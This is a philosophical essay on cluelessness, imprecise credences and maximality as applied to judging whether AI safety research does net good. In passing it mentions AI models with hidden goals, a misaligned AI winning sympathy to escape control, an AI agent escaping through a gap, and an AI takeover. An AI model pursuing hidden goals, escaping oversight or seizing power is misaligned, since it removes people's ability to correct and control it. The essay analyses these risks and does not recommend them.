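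Even a probability that seems obvious can hide how little evidence supports it. Suppose you have seen one coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and know nothing about another coin. Someone with exact probabilities will probably give heads one half for both coins, although they have far more evidence about the first. Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the difference appears when new evidence arrives, since another head hardly changes the estimate for the first coin but changes the estimate for the second a lot. This reply is fair for coins, where symmetry at least suggests a starting point, but the reasons for thinking that a lost week is dangerous and the reasons for thinking that it is harmless have no comparable symmetry.

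Treating every value in a range as equally likely doesn't solve the problem. As with the unseen book that might or might not be red, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, so the sign can change without any new evidence. If ranges of b of equal width are equally likely, the average of b is 0.055 and the expected change is 0.045 − 0.055 = −0.010, a slight benefit. If equal ratios are equally likely instead, b is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.02 as between 0.05 and 0.10. Its average falls to about 0.039, and the expected change becomes 0.045 − 0.039 = +0.006, a slight harm. Using ratios for t as well lowers its average to about 1.7 weeks, and the expected change becomes −0.005, a slight benefit again.

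A supposedly neutral distribution can also produce confident conclusions without evidence to support them. In one version of the Doomsday argument, such a distribution and the number of people born so far imply, with 95% confidence, that the total number ever born will be at most 20 times that number. Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, blames this prediction on the use of a single distribution to represent ignorance, and argues that a set of distributions avoids it.

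Imprecise credences represent a person's beliefs as a set of probability functions. Greaves suggests that the set should include every function that the evidence supports equally well. For example, the average of h might take every value from 0.01 to 0.04 across the set. When new evidence arrives, the person updates each function in the usual way. An expected value is indeterminate if it is positive on some functions in the set and negative on others.

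Orthodox Bayesians would tell this person to keep thinking, but *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* (Weirich) argues that reflection cannot make up for missing information, so a probability may stay imprecise however long one thinks. Others think the evidence always supports some exact probability, but people lack the computing power to find it. Critics also object that imprecise credences can lead someone to turn down a guaranteed profit offered in two steps.

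A set of probability functions can be too wide to be useful, because someone who rules nothing out, perhaps from modesty, can't learn from evidence. Suppose they give the claim that faster AI progress is harmful every probability from 0 to 1, then find evidence that is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Their range is still 0 to 1, because no evidence moves a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the functions in between still cover the rest of the interval. If they had started with a range from 0.1 to 0.9, the same evidence would have moved it to between 0.5 and about 0.99.

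### Maximality and its rivals

With a set of functions, "choose the option with the highest expected value" no longer picks out a single option. Maximality is one way to extend that rule. Let P be the set, and let E_p(A) be the expected value of option A on the probability function p. Then:

- A is better than B if and only if E_p(A) > E_p(B) for every p in P.
- An option is permissible if no available alternative is better than it.

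If P contains only one function, this rule is ordinary maximisation of expected value. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that two alternative rules, E-admissibility and maximin, also reduce to expected value maximisation in that case.

To compare the rules, suppose the set is as wide as the illustrative ranges allow, so that the expected change in risk ranges from −0.14 to +0.19 percentage points. Suppose also that the background risk, the probability of catastrophe without the project, is 20% on every function in the set. The risk is then 20% if the researcher refrains and between 19.86% and 20.19% if the researcher goes ahead.

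| Rule | An option is impermissible if | Verdict on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | one alternative has a higher expected value on every function | Go ahead or refrain |
| E-admissibility | it does not have the highest expected value on any function | Go ahead or refrain |
| Maximin expected value | its lowest expected value is below an alternative's lowest | Refrain |
| Interval dominance | its highest expected value is below an alternative's lowest | Go ahead or refrain |

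Only maximin gives an answer, because it compares only the worst cases, and 20.19% is worse than 20%. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) thinks that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely does not require it. A person who follows maximin can also end up paying to avoid free information.

The verdict also depends on holding the background risk fixed. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) defines maximality by the difference between two options on each probability function, whereas maximin and interval dominance rate each option separately. Suppose the set has just two functions. On one, the background risk is 40% and the project lowers it by 0.05 points. On the other, the background risk is 10% and the project raises it by 0.10 points. The worst case is 40% without the project and 39.95% with it, so maximin now recommends going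 ahead. Maximality still permits either choice.

Interval dominance is too weak because it rates options separately. If the project lowered the risk by 0.05 percentage points on both functions, it would be better whichever function was right, and maximality would require it. But the risk would range from 9.95% to 39.95% with the project and from 10% to 40% without it. These ranges overlap almost completely, so interval dominance would still permit not doing the project. Because estimates of the total risk from AI differ by far more than any one project could change that risk, interval dominance would hardly ever settle a choice about safety research.

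Maximality and E-admissibility can differ only when there are more than two options. Troffaes gives an example with a coin that lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 2.35 either way. Whatever the probability of heads, at least one of the two risky bets has a higher expected value than the safe one, so E-admissibility excludes the safe bet. Maximality permits it, because neither risky bet is better than the safe one across the whole range. This looks like a fault in maximality, because someone who chose between the risky bets at random, with a 20% chance of taking the first and an 80% chance of taking the second, would expect 2.40 however the coin landed, which is more than the safe bet pays.

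Mogensen still prefers maximality on balance, partly because E-admissibility does not allow a common kind of caution. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they prefer known odds. No single probability function supports both preferences, but maximality allows them.

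Greaves objects that if both options are simply permitted, the researcher can pick one as casually as if they were equally good, which may seem too relaxed to someone worried about contributing to a catastrophe. She also considers a stricter rule, which permits an option only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any of the probability functions. That rule would forbid both doing the project and refraining from it. On the account she finds most promising, it is indeterminate whether either option is permitted, although the researcher still has to do one or the other. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, takes the variety of such theories as a sign that it is not obvious what it means for someone with imprecise credences to have no idea what to do.

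### Mogensen's two charities

Mogensen uses maximality to question a comparison that effective altruists consider easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 each. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saved the life of a child under five for about $4,500. If saving a life is better than granting a wish, the malaria charity seems plainly better. Mogensen's argument against this has five premises:

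1. The donor wants only to do as much good as possible, counting everyone equally.
2. On any reasonable probability function, nearly all the difference in expected value between the charities comes from their possible long-term effects.
3. When evidence is incomplete and conflicting, a rational person has a set of probability functions.
4. The evidence about long-term effects is so ambiguous that Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value on at least one function in the set.
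5. Maximality is the correct rule of choice.

So the donor does not have to prefer the malaria charity. The donor does not have to prefer Make-A-Wish either, because the malaria charity does better on other functions.

The premise about the long term depends on how large the future could be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point could be worth at least a hundred million lives. Saving children from malaria presumably changes that risk a little, through its effects on population, economic growth, technology and the environment, but nobody knows in which direction. Even the effect on population is unclear. Some studies find that when fewer children die, parents have correspondingly fewer children, while others find that births fall by less than one for each death averted.

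The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which Mogensen admits cannot be proved. There is no agreed theory of how wide a set of credences should be for a given body of evidence, and people do not always know what their evidence is. Mogensen therefore appeals to intuition, which he considers strong and widely shared enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal cluelessness* argues that the paper understates the uncertainty, for example by ignoring what alien civilisations might do with the space that humans would otherwise settle.

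Together with maximality, though, the premise means that a single function on which Make-A-Wish does better is enough to block the conclusion that we should prefer the malaria charity, even if that function is at the very edge of the set. Someone who is less sure that all five premises are true than that the malaria charity is better can reasonably reject one of the premises. Mogensen is inclined to think that the usual ranking is right, and claims only that we cannot rule out maximality and that no satisfactory decision theory yet supports the ranking.

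The argument is also weaker when the donor has more than two options. Suppose Make-A-Wish comes out ahead on some probability function because bednets increase the population and a larger population is harmful. On that function, a charity that provides family planning would presumably be better still. If every function has some such alternative, Make-A-Wish is never the best option, and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality excludes it only if a single alternative is better on every function. Mogensen doubts that suitable alternatives exist, because many programmes that looked sensible have had no effect or made matters worse.

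### What carries over to safety research

If the premises about imprecise credences and maximality are right, they apply to safety research unchanged. The premise about motives does too, for researchers who want to do as much good as possible.

The premise about long-term effects needs more care. Saving a child's life is a tiny benefit compared with the possible effects on the far future, so a very small change in the probability of extinction can outweigh it. But the intended benefit of safety research is itself a change in the probability of catastrophe. In the example, b and h × t are in the same units and the size of the future multiplies both equally, so a large future is no reason to think the side effect outweighs the benefit. Anyone who claims that it might has to argue that h × t could be as large as b for the particular project.

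There is such an argument for RLHF, because improving a product that millions of people use could plausibly bring powerful AI forward by weeks. Much other safety research is unlikely to have that effect, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Suppose a test for hidden goals in AI models has the same range of direct benefits but almost no commercial use, and speeds up AI by at most a day. Then h × t is at most 0.05 × 1/7, or about 0.007 points, which is less than the smallest value of b. The test therefore lowers the risk on every function in the set, so maximality requires developing it if the only alternative is to do nothing.

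The premise about ambiguous evidence therefore needs separate support for each project, which evidence about bednets does not provide. Mogensen gives a general reason to doubt attempts to reduce extinction risk, including raising awareness of the dangers of AI. He argues that there is no good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims, nor any prospect of getting it, and that intuitive guesses have a poor record where people can check them. He therefore expects that maximality will not make such work obligatory. His argument is a good reason to widen the range for b, but the sign is indeterminate only if that range extends below h × t on some defensible function, and a project that merely fails has an effect near zero rather than a harmful one.

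Preventing human extinction has a positive expected value only if the future it preserves is good on average. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that people may know little or nothing about whether the future will be good, and that a strong form of this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities.

### Why a wide range is not enough

The range of −0.14 to +0.19 covers possible outcomes, not expected values, so it doesn't show that the expected value has no sign. Trammell also insists that being clueless is more than facing actions whose possible results vary widely. A lottery ticket's payout varies enormously, but anyone who knows the odds can calculate its expected value.

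Not knowing the odds is not enough either. Mogensen repeats an example from the philosopher James Joyce. An urn contains coins with a black side and a grey side. For every coin that lands grey with probability x, another lands grey with probability 1 − x. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. The evidence leaves open every chance of grey from 0 to 1, because the coin could have any bias. But the contents of the urn are symmetrical, so the right credence that it will land grey is exactly one half. Joyce used the case against a proposal that one's credences should cover every chance the evidence leaves open.

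Similarly, h could lie anywhere from −0.01 to +0.05 while the evidence supported a single average within that range. Suppose the averages of t and b are settled at their midpoints and h is independent of t. The sign of the expected change is then indeterminate if the defensible averages of h fall on both sides of the break-even rate of 0.024. If the evidence limits the average of h to between 0.01 and 0.02, the expected change lies between about −0.03 and −0.01, and the project is beneficial in expectation on every function, even though it may turn out badly. If the evidence instead limits the average to the equally narrow range between 0.02 and 0.03, the expected change runs from −0.01 to about +0.01, and its sign is indeterminate.

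To show that the sign is indeterminate, one must therefore show that no weighting of the possibilities that falls on one side of the break-even rate is better supported than those that fall on the other. Difficulty in choosing between them is not enough. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes cluelessness from ordinary difficulty, in which someone has not yet reached a conclusion but accepts that others with different evidence might reasonably reach one. A person may also have some reason to prefer one weighting. For example, the ratio scale for b seemed arbitrary earlier, but someone who knew that most research projects achieve little and a few achieve a lot would have a reason to use it.

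The case for indeterminacy is fairly strong for RLHF research, even without the extreme values of h. Whether a lost week adds 0.02 or 0.03 points depends on how much of the harm from lost time an overhang would have caused anyway, how much more useful late safety research is than early research, and whether early products made governments act sooner. No experiment or track record yet favours either figure. Anyone who gives the research a definite sign has to explain why the evidence favours one of them, and a better estimate of how many people used ChatGPT would not help much with that.

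## Consequences nobody has thought of

The comparison that favored the test for hidden goals in AI models included only two effects, the test's benefit and a speedup of AI by at most a day. The speedup is so small that the benefit outweighs it on every probability function in the set, but the test could have other effects. Companies might train their models until they pass it, which could make any remaining hidden goals harder to find. Descriptions of the test might end up in later models' training data. There may also be consequences that nobody has thought of yet.

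*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that we cannot say whether any attempt to improve the world as a whole does more good than harm, because we are unaware of some of its possible consequences. We may not have thought of a consequence at all, or we may have thought of it only in rough outline. In 2017, for example, a researcher could easily have realised that training on human feedback might help companies sell AI, but it would have been much harder to imagine ChatGPT's sudden popularity. Without such details, it is hard to judge how much weight to give the effect on sales.

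### Three premises

DiGiovanni's restatement of June 2026 concerns people who want to do as much good as possible, counting everyone equally wherever and whenever they live. It has three premises:

1. **Normative:** to prefer one action to another on these grounds, a person needs more than a rule of thumb in its favour. They need reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
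2. **Conceptual:** if the person's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no reason to expect the idealised verdict to favour either action, or to be a tie.
3. **Empirical:** our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody is ever justified in preferring one action to another because of its total consequences. People may still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

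The normative premise does not require anyone to know what their idealised self would conclude. Suppose someone can bet on a fair coin toss, gaining $3 if they win and losing $1 if they lose. An ideal reasoner might be able to predict the toss, and would then value the bet at either +$3 or −$1. A person who can't predict it should still expect that valuation to average +$1, and so has good reason to bet.

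DiGiovanni thinks critics would do best to attack the empirical premise, or the part of the conceptual premise that rules out acting on a best guess. The empirical premise is the boldest because it covers every pair of actions. Someone who doubts only that we can know whether safety research is good or bad on balance can accept a much weaker version.

### Expected value when the outcomes are vague

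Calculating an ordinary expected value requires a complete list of outcomes. DiGiovanni adapts the calculation for people who can't write one. They start with the hypotheses they have thought of and add a catch-all for every possible future those hypotheses leave out. They then imagine more specific versions of each hypothesis and give each version a value. Since no single way of weighting the versions is justified, they use a set of probability distributions and calculate an expected value under each.

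One hypothesis might be that a misaligned superintelligence takes over. In one version it turns everything within reach into paperclips, and in another it leaves humans 1% of the space it controls. One distribution gives these versions weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and a second reverses them. If the versions are worth 0 and 1, the expected value of the takeover is 0.2 under the first distribution and 0.8 under the second.

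DiGiovanni then compares actions by the rule of maximality. If a future run by people were worth 100, preventing the takeover would be better on both distributions, despite the vagueness. The comparison fails only if we are also very unsure how good a future run by people would be, or what else trying to prevent a takeover would change. DiGiovanni argues that we are unsure of both.

Replacing the catch-all with categories that cover every possible future, according to whether alignment succeeds, whether one AI or many become powerful, and so on, creates too many categories to reason about. Ten yes-or-no questions already produce 1,024, and twenty produce over a million. People can reason about only a few, and those remain vague. DiGiovanni gives the example of a campaign for the welfare of AI systems, in a future where it is hard to tell which systems are conscious and most people want to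 keep them under tight control. The campaign might prevent terrible cruelty to conscious machines, or it might help a misaligned AI win the sympathy it needs to escape. The category is described too vaguely to tell which matters more.

Even on DiGiovanni's own rule, though, some actions can be better than others. A competition for critiques of the argument attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley won first prize partly by pointing out that some actions are not best on any distribution. Under standard assumptions, choosing at random among other actions, with suitable odds, then does better on every distribution, as it did in the case of the safe bet that paid 2.35. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, found the argument neat but doubted that it gives much guidance. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one distribution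 and terrible on another, where the right thing is to leave and campaign for a pause.

### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

The simplest reply is that if we have no idea what the unknown effects are, they favour neither option and cancel out in expectation. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this argument about how any act changes who is born over the coming thousands of years. That is a case of simple cluelessness, like helping the old lady across the road, and the reply works for such cases.

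DiGiovanni denies that we can assume the effects nobody has thought of cancel out. Suppose a researcher assumes that the unknown effects of the hidden-goals test balance exactly, and then realises that companies could train models to pass it. This might suggest that such projects tend to have hidden harms, including more that she hasn't found. It might also suggest that she has now found the main harm, or that she notices harms more easily than benefits, in which case the effects she has missed are mostly good. It would be a strange coincidence if these possibilities balanced exactly.

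The problem is worse because the possibilities that occur to people are a biased sample. People who want to act tend to think of reasons acting would help, while people who fear blame tend to think of ways it could go wrong. People also pick up ideas from their friends and the founders of their field. One reader of the 2026 restatement replied that this was good news, since anyone who knows the direction of a bias can correct for it. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions and does not show which bias is stronger.

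In July 2026 DiGiovanni held a public question session, *AMA* ("ask me anything"), where someone posted a question on behalf of Anthropic's AI model Claude. Claude cited Joyce's urn of two-coloured coins, where symmetry makes one half the right credence in grey, and asked why lopsided distributions should be included for the catch-all (the possibilities nobody has thought of) if symmetry excludes them for the urn. DiGiovanni replied that nobody has a complete standard for setting credences. He starts as an orthodox Bayesian would, and when the choice between several distributions seems arbitrary, he includes them all. He also thought biased sampling can be a reason to doubt that the catch-all is symmetric.

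This is a good answer to the claim that unknown effects cancel exactly, but not to the claim that they are small. Claude then asked whether these biases justify only a limited spread, and the sign of the overall effect depends on the answer. On the least favourable function in the earlier example, the hidden-goals test still lowers the risk of catastrophe by just under 0.003 percentage points. The test therefore remains beneficial on every function if the average of the unknown effects lies between −0.002 and +0.002 points, but the sign is indeterminate if the range is −0.01 to +0.01.

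A harm of 0.003 points is about a 1 in 35,000 chance of catastrophe, and it is hard to be sure that the unknown effects of new safety research at an AI company are smaller than that. But that function combines the lowest benefit with the greatest acceleration. With b and h at their midpoints, an unknown harm would have to be almost twenty times as large to reverse the sign. Anyone who could justify a somewhat higher minimum for the benefit would have much less need to worry about the catch-all.

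### A model with four futures

To show how unawareness could affect a real decision, DiGiovanni models one piece of safety research. In the model, civilisation could soon settle permanently into one of several states. The values of an AI that has taken power from humans might prevail and spread through space, or those of relatively benevolent people, or those of relatively malevolent people. A fourth category, "other", is the catch-all, and includes futures in which nobody from Earth ever settles space. The research changes how likely each future is, but not how good it is:

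change in value = sum over the four futures of (change in probability × value)

The changes in probability must add up to zero. Each cell below multiplies the change in a future's probability by its value.

| Case | Rogue AI | Benevolent humans | Malevolent humans | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Benevolent people create a very good future | −0.020 × 0.7 | +0.010 × 2.0 | +0.001 × −0.2 | +0.009 × 0 | +0.0058 |
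| 2. They create a much less good one | −0.020 × 0.7 | +0.010 × 0.2 | +0.001 × −0.2 | +0.009 × 0 | −0.0122 |
| 3. The work makes rogue AI less likely | −0.005 × 0 | +0.010 × 0.6 | +0.005 × −0.1 | −0.010 × 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| 4. The work makes rogue AI more likely | +0.005 × 0 | +0.010 × 0.6 | +0.005 × −0.1 | −0.020 × 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| 5. Benevolent humans gain what rogue AI loses | −0.002 × 0.1 | +0.002 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0 × −0.2 | +0.0010 |
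| 6. Most of the gain goes to "other" | −0.002 × 0.1 | +0.0004 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | +0.0016 × −0.2 | −0.0003 |

DiGiovanni describes these numbers as "pulled out of thin air", so they are not estimates of what safety research does. He uses them to show how easily the sign changes within ranges that he thinks nobody has good reason to narrow. For example, the value of a benevolent human future runs from 0.2 to 2, and that of a rogue AI future from 0 to 1.

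In case 1, the work does good only if the benevolent future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue one. The threshold is this high because only half of the probability taken from the rogue future goes to the benevolent one, while most of the rest goes to "other" futures worth nothing. If the benevolent future received that share too, it would need to be worth only about 0.75, barely more than the rogue one. So the reversal depends on what replaces rogue AI as well as on how good people are.

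The model also lets the value of each future vary independently, which DiGiovanni acknowledges is a simplification. But some reasons for thinking that a rogue AI would create something valuable are also reasons for optimism about people. For example, any advanced civilisation might tend to reflect and become wiser. If the two values rise and fall together, case 2 may not be a defensible combination. As with the range for h, the evidence has to leave 0.2 open as the average value of a benevolent human future, not just as one possible outcome.

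### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

DiGiovanni distinguishes outcome robustness from implementation robustness, a distinction he credits to Anni Leskelä. An intervention has outcome robustness if changing its target in the intended direction would make the world better overall. It has implementation robustness if it would change the target in that direction without other effects that outweigh the gain. Cases 1 and 2 test whether preventing a rogue AI future is good, while cases 3 to 6 test whether AI safety work prevents one and what else it does.

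One worry about outcome robustness is that a nearly aligned AI could be worse than human extinction. An AI that cared nothing for people might kill everyone but would have little reason to keep conscious beings in misery, whereas one that had learned most of what humans care about, with one serious mistake, might fill the future with minds like ours in terrible conditions. A harmless example of how this could happen comes from 2019, when a coding error at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward while a language model was training overnight with RLHF. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which OpenAI had told its raters to mark very low.

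Suppose a future with an indifferent AI is worth 0, one with an aligned AI is worth 100, and one with a nearly aligned AI is worth −1,000. Some alignment research makes the indifferent AI one percentage point less likely, the aligned AI 0.9 points more likely, and the nearly aligned AI 0.1 points more likely. The expected value then changes by 0.009 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.1. The research does harm overall even though it makes catastrophe less likely, because the catastrophes that remain are worse on average.

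This is a real possibility, but it depends on giving a very bad outcome a tenth of the probability, and nobody has data to support that figure. Safety research can also reduce the risk. Checking training code for reversed signs makes a near miss less likely, and it is hard to see how the intended effect of such checks would make the future worse. The worry is more serious for research that makes AI share human values in general than for research that catches particular errors.

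A gentler version of the worry is that an AI takeover might not be so bad. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how AI safety work might backfire, includes Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that AIs not exactly aligned with humans might be much better than us, in which case alignment would keep a less sophisticated species in charge of the universe forever. Karnofsky thinks AI involves too many considerations that point in opposite directions. People who care about the total value of the future, and not only about preventing a takeover, have to take this into account.

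RLHF research may have failed on implementation robustness, the more familiar problem, by making AI more profitable. DiGiovanni adds that safety measures could make companies complacent, or intensify a race that ends in a war with new weapons of mass destruction. A project can also fail by taking people away from other work. Suppose the hidden-goals test lowers the risk by 0.05 points, but also creates a 50% chance that a colleague who was about to start a project like RLHF research joins the test instead. On one function, the colleague's project would have lowered the risk by 0.14 points, so the expected loss is 0.07 points and the test does net harm. On another, the project would have raised the risk by 0.19 points, so diverting the colleague adds to the test's benefit. The sign of the test's overall effect is now indeterminate, only because it is indeterminate whether diverting the colleague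 does good or harm.

### A thousandth of a life per hundred dollars

Greaves and MacAskill reject the idea that vagueness of this kind undermines work on AI risk. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They allow for imprecise credences, but think no reasonable set of them includes a probability function on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they greatly underestimate how often such efforts might backfire.

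The figure of 0.001 lives saved in expectation looks cautious because the future could be so large. If it could contain a trillion people, reaching that figure requires reducing the risk of extinction by only one part in 10¹⁵, so work that helps at all will probably exceed it easily. But the size of the future multiplies harms as much as benefits, so Greaves and MacAskill are really claiming that the work does more good than harm in expectation.

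It is hard to call the view that efforts to reduce AI risk do harm on average unreasonable, given Altman's testimony that warnings about AI helped to start OpenAI. Harm is less plausible from a well-chosen project with little commercial value, and a donor with $100 can fund that kind of project instead of the average one. Greaves and MacAskill's position is easier to defend if they mean the best available work.

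They also argue that unawareness is no more fundamental a challenge than ordinary uncertainty, since people can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni replies that someone who is merely uncertain can specify the outcomes they are weighing, whereas someone who is unaware can't. But in ordinary decisions, unlike dice rolls and lotteries, people who are merely uncertain can rarely specify the outcomes very precisely either.

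### Why ordinary decisions are different

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objects that people choosing a job or a place to live also have no exact model of the consequences and are bound to overlook some. If they are not clueless, he argues, it is unclear why someone trying to improve the world would be.

DiGiovanni replies that unawareness comes in degrees, and that it prevents a comparison only once the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Everyday decisions, such as taking an aspirin for a headache, usually stay below that threshold because we have a good understanding of how the action works and a long record of success with it. Nobody has either for the long-term effects of superintelligence, and DiGiovanni thinks people trying to improve the far future have a poor record of noticing what matters most.

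In the July session, a participant asked whether a good theory of movements that try to shape powerful technologies would help. DiGiovanni suspected it would not, because researchers could test it only on near-term predictions, and accuracy on those might not carry over to long-term ones. But he thought people are clueless mainly because they lack the right theory, not because no theory could help, and that very advanced AI might provide one. He guessed that we are already slightly less clueless than people were centuries ago, because rapid progress in AI is evidence about the forces that will govern the far future.

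The reply answers Ngo in principle, since a difference of degree can still matter, but it doesn't show where safety research falls on that scale. An engineer who closes the gap through which an AI agent escaped understands the mechanism and can soon check whether the repair works. The same engineer has neither advantage when estimating how the repair affects the total value of the next billion years. Most safety researchers are asking a question of intermediate difficulty, whether their work makes a catastrophe less likely in the next decade or two. DiGiovanni would say that the arrival of superintelligence is too unfamiliar for confidence even over that period. That is a reason to use wide ranges in estimates, but some of the relevant mechanisms, such as competition between companies, are well known, so we may be clueless about the effects of some safety projects and not others.

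### Is unawareness just a lack of time to think?

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) suggests that people often have all the relevant facts but have not yet worked out what follows from them. Someone may know that people who give up beef eat more chicken, and that a chicken provides far less food than a cow. They may still need an argument, but no new facts, to see that a campaign against beef might increase the number of animals on factory farms.

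If unawareness is unfinished thinking, West argues, we can estimate how much is left. Let v be the current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and R the expected squared distance between v and the estimate that unlimited thought would reach. West assumes that a rational person can't predict which way further thought will move the estimate, since otherwise they should move it already. A standard result called Cantelli's inequality then limits the probability that the sign will change:

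P(change of sign) ≤ 1 / [1 + (v/√R)²]

The limit is 50% if v equals √R, 10% if v is three times √R, and about 1% if v is ten times √R. To estimate R, West looks at how much the estimate has moved so far. He expects people to think of the considerations that seem most important first, so the changes should shrink as they keep thinking.

Chess programs do something similar. In one of West's examples, Stockfish, the leading program, changes its preferred move on the 16th round of its search and changes back on the 18th. It stops on the 20th, after preferring the same move for three rounds. One commenter objected that chess programs learn from huge numbers of games, so each new position resembles earlier ones, while the future may not resemble the past. West answered that the inequality holds for any distribution, but agreed that the estimate of R depends on the distribution.

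West's method helps people decide when to stop thinking, but it answers only part of the argument. It deals with implications that people have not worked out, and West says it can't make up for bad information about the world. An estimate may also be stable only because someone keeps considering the same kinds of consequences. If biased sampling hides a whole class of harms, R will look small until somebody finds one of them.

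West also starts from a single number v, which DiGiovanni thinks we lack. Suppose v is +3 on one function and −3 on another, and √R is 1 on both. The work is then good on one function and bad on the other, and the inequality gives at most a 10% chance on each that further thought would change the verdict. West's essay reached the competition's shortlist, but Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges' minds "have not been significantly changed" by the winning entries. That is weak evidence against the critics, since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

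### How often has the sign changed before?

DiGiovanni argues partly from history. If people who tried to improve the world kept discovering considerations that reversed their conclusions, there are probably more to come. In the July session, *AMA*, West asked for the clearest example of people who were confident that an action was good, learned something, and became confident that it was bad. DiGiovanni offered the campaign against beef, but he thought the standard was too strict, because a move from a hesitant "good" to an equally hesitant "bad" also shows that the first verdict was not robust.

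West also doubted the examples from AI safety. DiGiovanni had written that early warnings about AI presumably seemed robustly good, before people realised that the warnings might attract people to build it. But Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011, and West remembers someone arguing at a 2015 conference that Yudkowsky's institute did more harm than good for this reason. People had already thought of the danger, though they may have misjudged its size. In West's experience, effective altruists now mostly discuss more precise versions of what they discussed in 2016, with plenty of new evidence but few new kinds of hypothesis.

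DiGiovanni replied that many of these people knew warnings might backfire but had no detailed picture of how, so they gave the possibility too little weight. This may be true, and a vague worry is easy to underrate. But almost any underestimated risk could be described this way, so counting such cases makes the record longer and each case in it less impressive. The AI example is also not a clear reversal, because people still disagree about whether the early warnings did more harm than good.

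The record would also need to show how often reversals happen and how large they are. Suppose a project does 1 unit of good if no overlooked consequence reverses its effect, and L units of harm if one does. Its expected value is positive as long as the probability of a reversal is below 1/(1 + L). If the harm would be as large as the benefit, that limit is 50%, and even a record in which a third of all projects turned out to be harmful would favour going ahead. If the harm would be nine times as large, the limit is 10%. Examples that people remember because they were surprising can't provide the frequency or the size of reversals, so a useful record would also have to count the projects whose sign did not change.

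Another participant thought that such a young movement was the wrong place to look for examples, and pointed instead to the alchemists who discovered gunpowder while searching for eternal life and could hardly have imagined modern warfare. Greaves and MacAskill similarly suggest that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have spread Christianity by force and never thought of speeding up science. West found such cases less convincing than they first appear, partly because studies of how long historical events matter tend to find weaker effects than one might imagine, but agreed that a lack of reversals so far does not rule out future ones. The participant who brought up gunpowder also noted that someone else would eventually have discovered it. The alchemists' counterfactual effect was therefore to make gunpowder available somewhat earlier, and it is still unknown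 whether that was good or bad overall.

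## The case for acting on a best guess

Even if a researcher accepts that overlooked consequences might reverse the effect of her work, orthodox Bayesians think she should form the best single estimate she can of its total effect, however shaky, and act on it. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, defends a version of this view. He agrees with Greaves that it is a mistake to jot down a few numbers about the far future and move on, but he thinks the mistake lies in stopping too soon rather than in using numbers.

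### A shaky estimate is still an estimate

A credence is resilient if more thought would hardly change it, and fragile if more thought probably would. A 50% credence that a fair coin will land heads is resilient, since a week of reflection wouldn't change it. Lewis thinks simple cluelessness is like this. Donating now instead of a second later might cause a hurricane or prevent one, but nobody could work out which, so it makes sense to ignore the question. In complex cases the estimates are fragile. Lewis expects that spending an hour, a week or a decade on whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-term future would change his central estimate, although most of his uncertainty would remain.

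Meanwhile he can use the estimate he has. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2020) recommends stating the number along with how easily it could change, for example "0.37, but an hour's thought would probably move it up or down by a factor of two".

The fragility of an estimate matters when further study could change the decision. Suppose a researcher values a project at +2 units, and a month of study would move her estimate to +12 or −8 with equal probability. Going ahead now is worth 2 units on average. Studying first is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6, because she would drop the project if the estimate fell to −8. The month of study is therefore worth up to 4 units. If the study could only move the estimate to +1 or +3, she would go ahead either way, so it would be worth nothing. If she has to decide tonight, she should act on her current estimate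 of +2, because she has no time to study.

This differs from Greaves's definition, on which a case is complex if the reasons on each side are hard to weigh. Some questions of that kind might stay unresolved however long we think about them. Lewis's advice would then be to act on the current guess, though these are the cases in which a single number is hardest to accept.

Lewis also thinks that sets of probability functions throw away useful judgments. Someone who says that the chance of rain tomorrow could be 5% or 70% usually has some impression of which is more reasonable. Maximality ignores that impression, so a single function in the set can block a comparison. Even if several studies and a systematic review all found that saving children from malaria increases the population, the set might still include a function that gives such studies too little weight to raise the probability above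 50%. DiGiovanni answers that the problem with naming one value is that it is arbitrary, not that it is difficult, because the evidence doesn't favour that value over many others. That is a fair point, but the edges of a set can be just as arbitrary, and maximality is very sensitive to them.

### Having to choose anyway

A simpler argument for using a single number is that everyone has to act. DiGiovanni quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who grants that humans can't generate precise credences but adds that "when it comes time to act, we still have to cash out our uncertainty".

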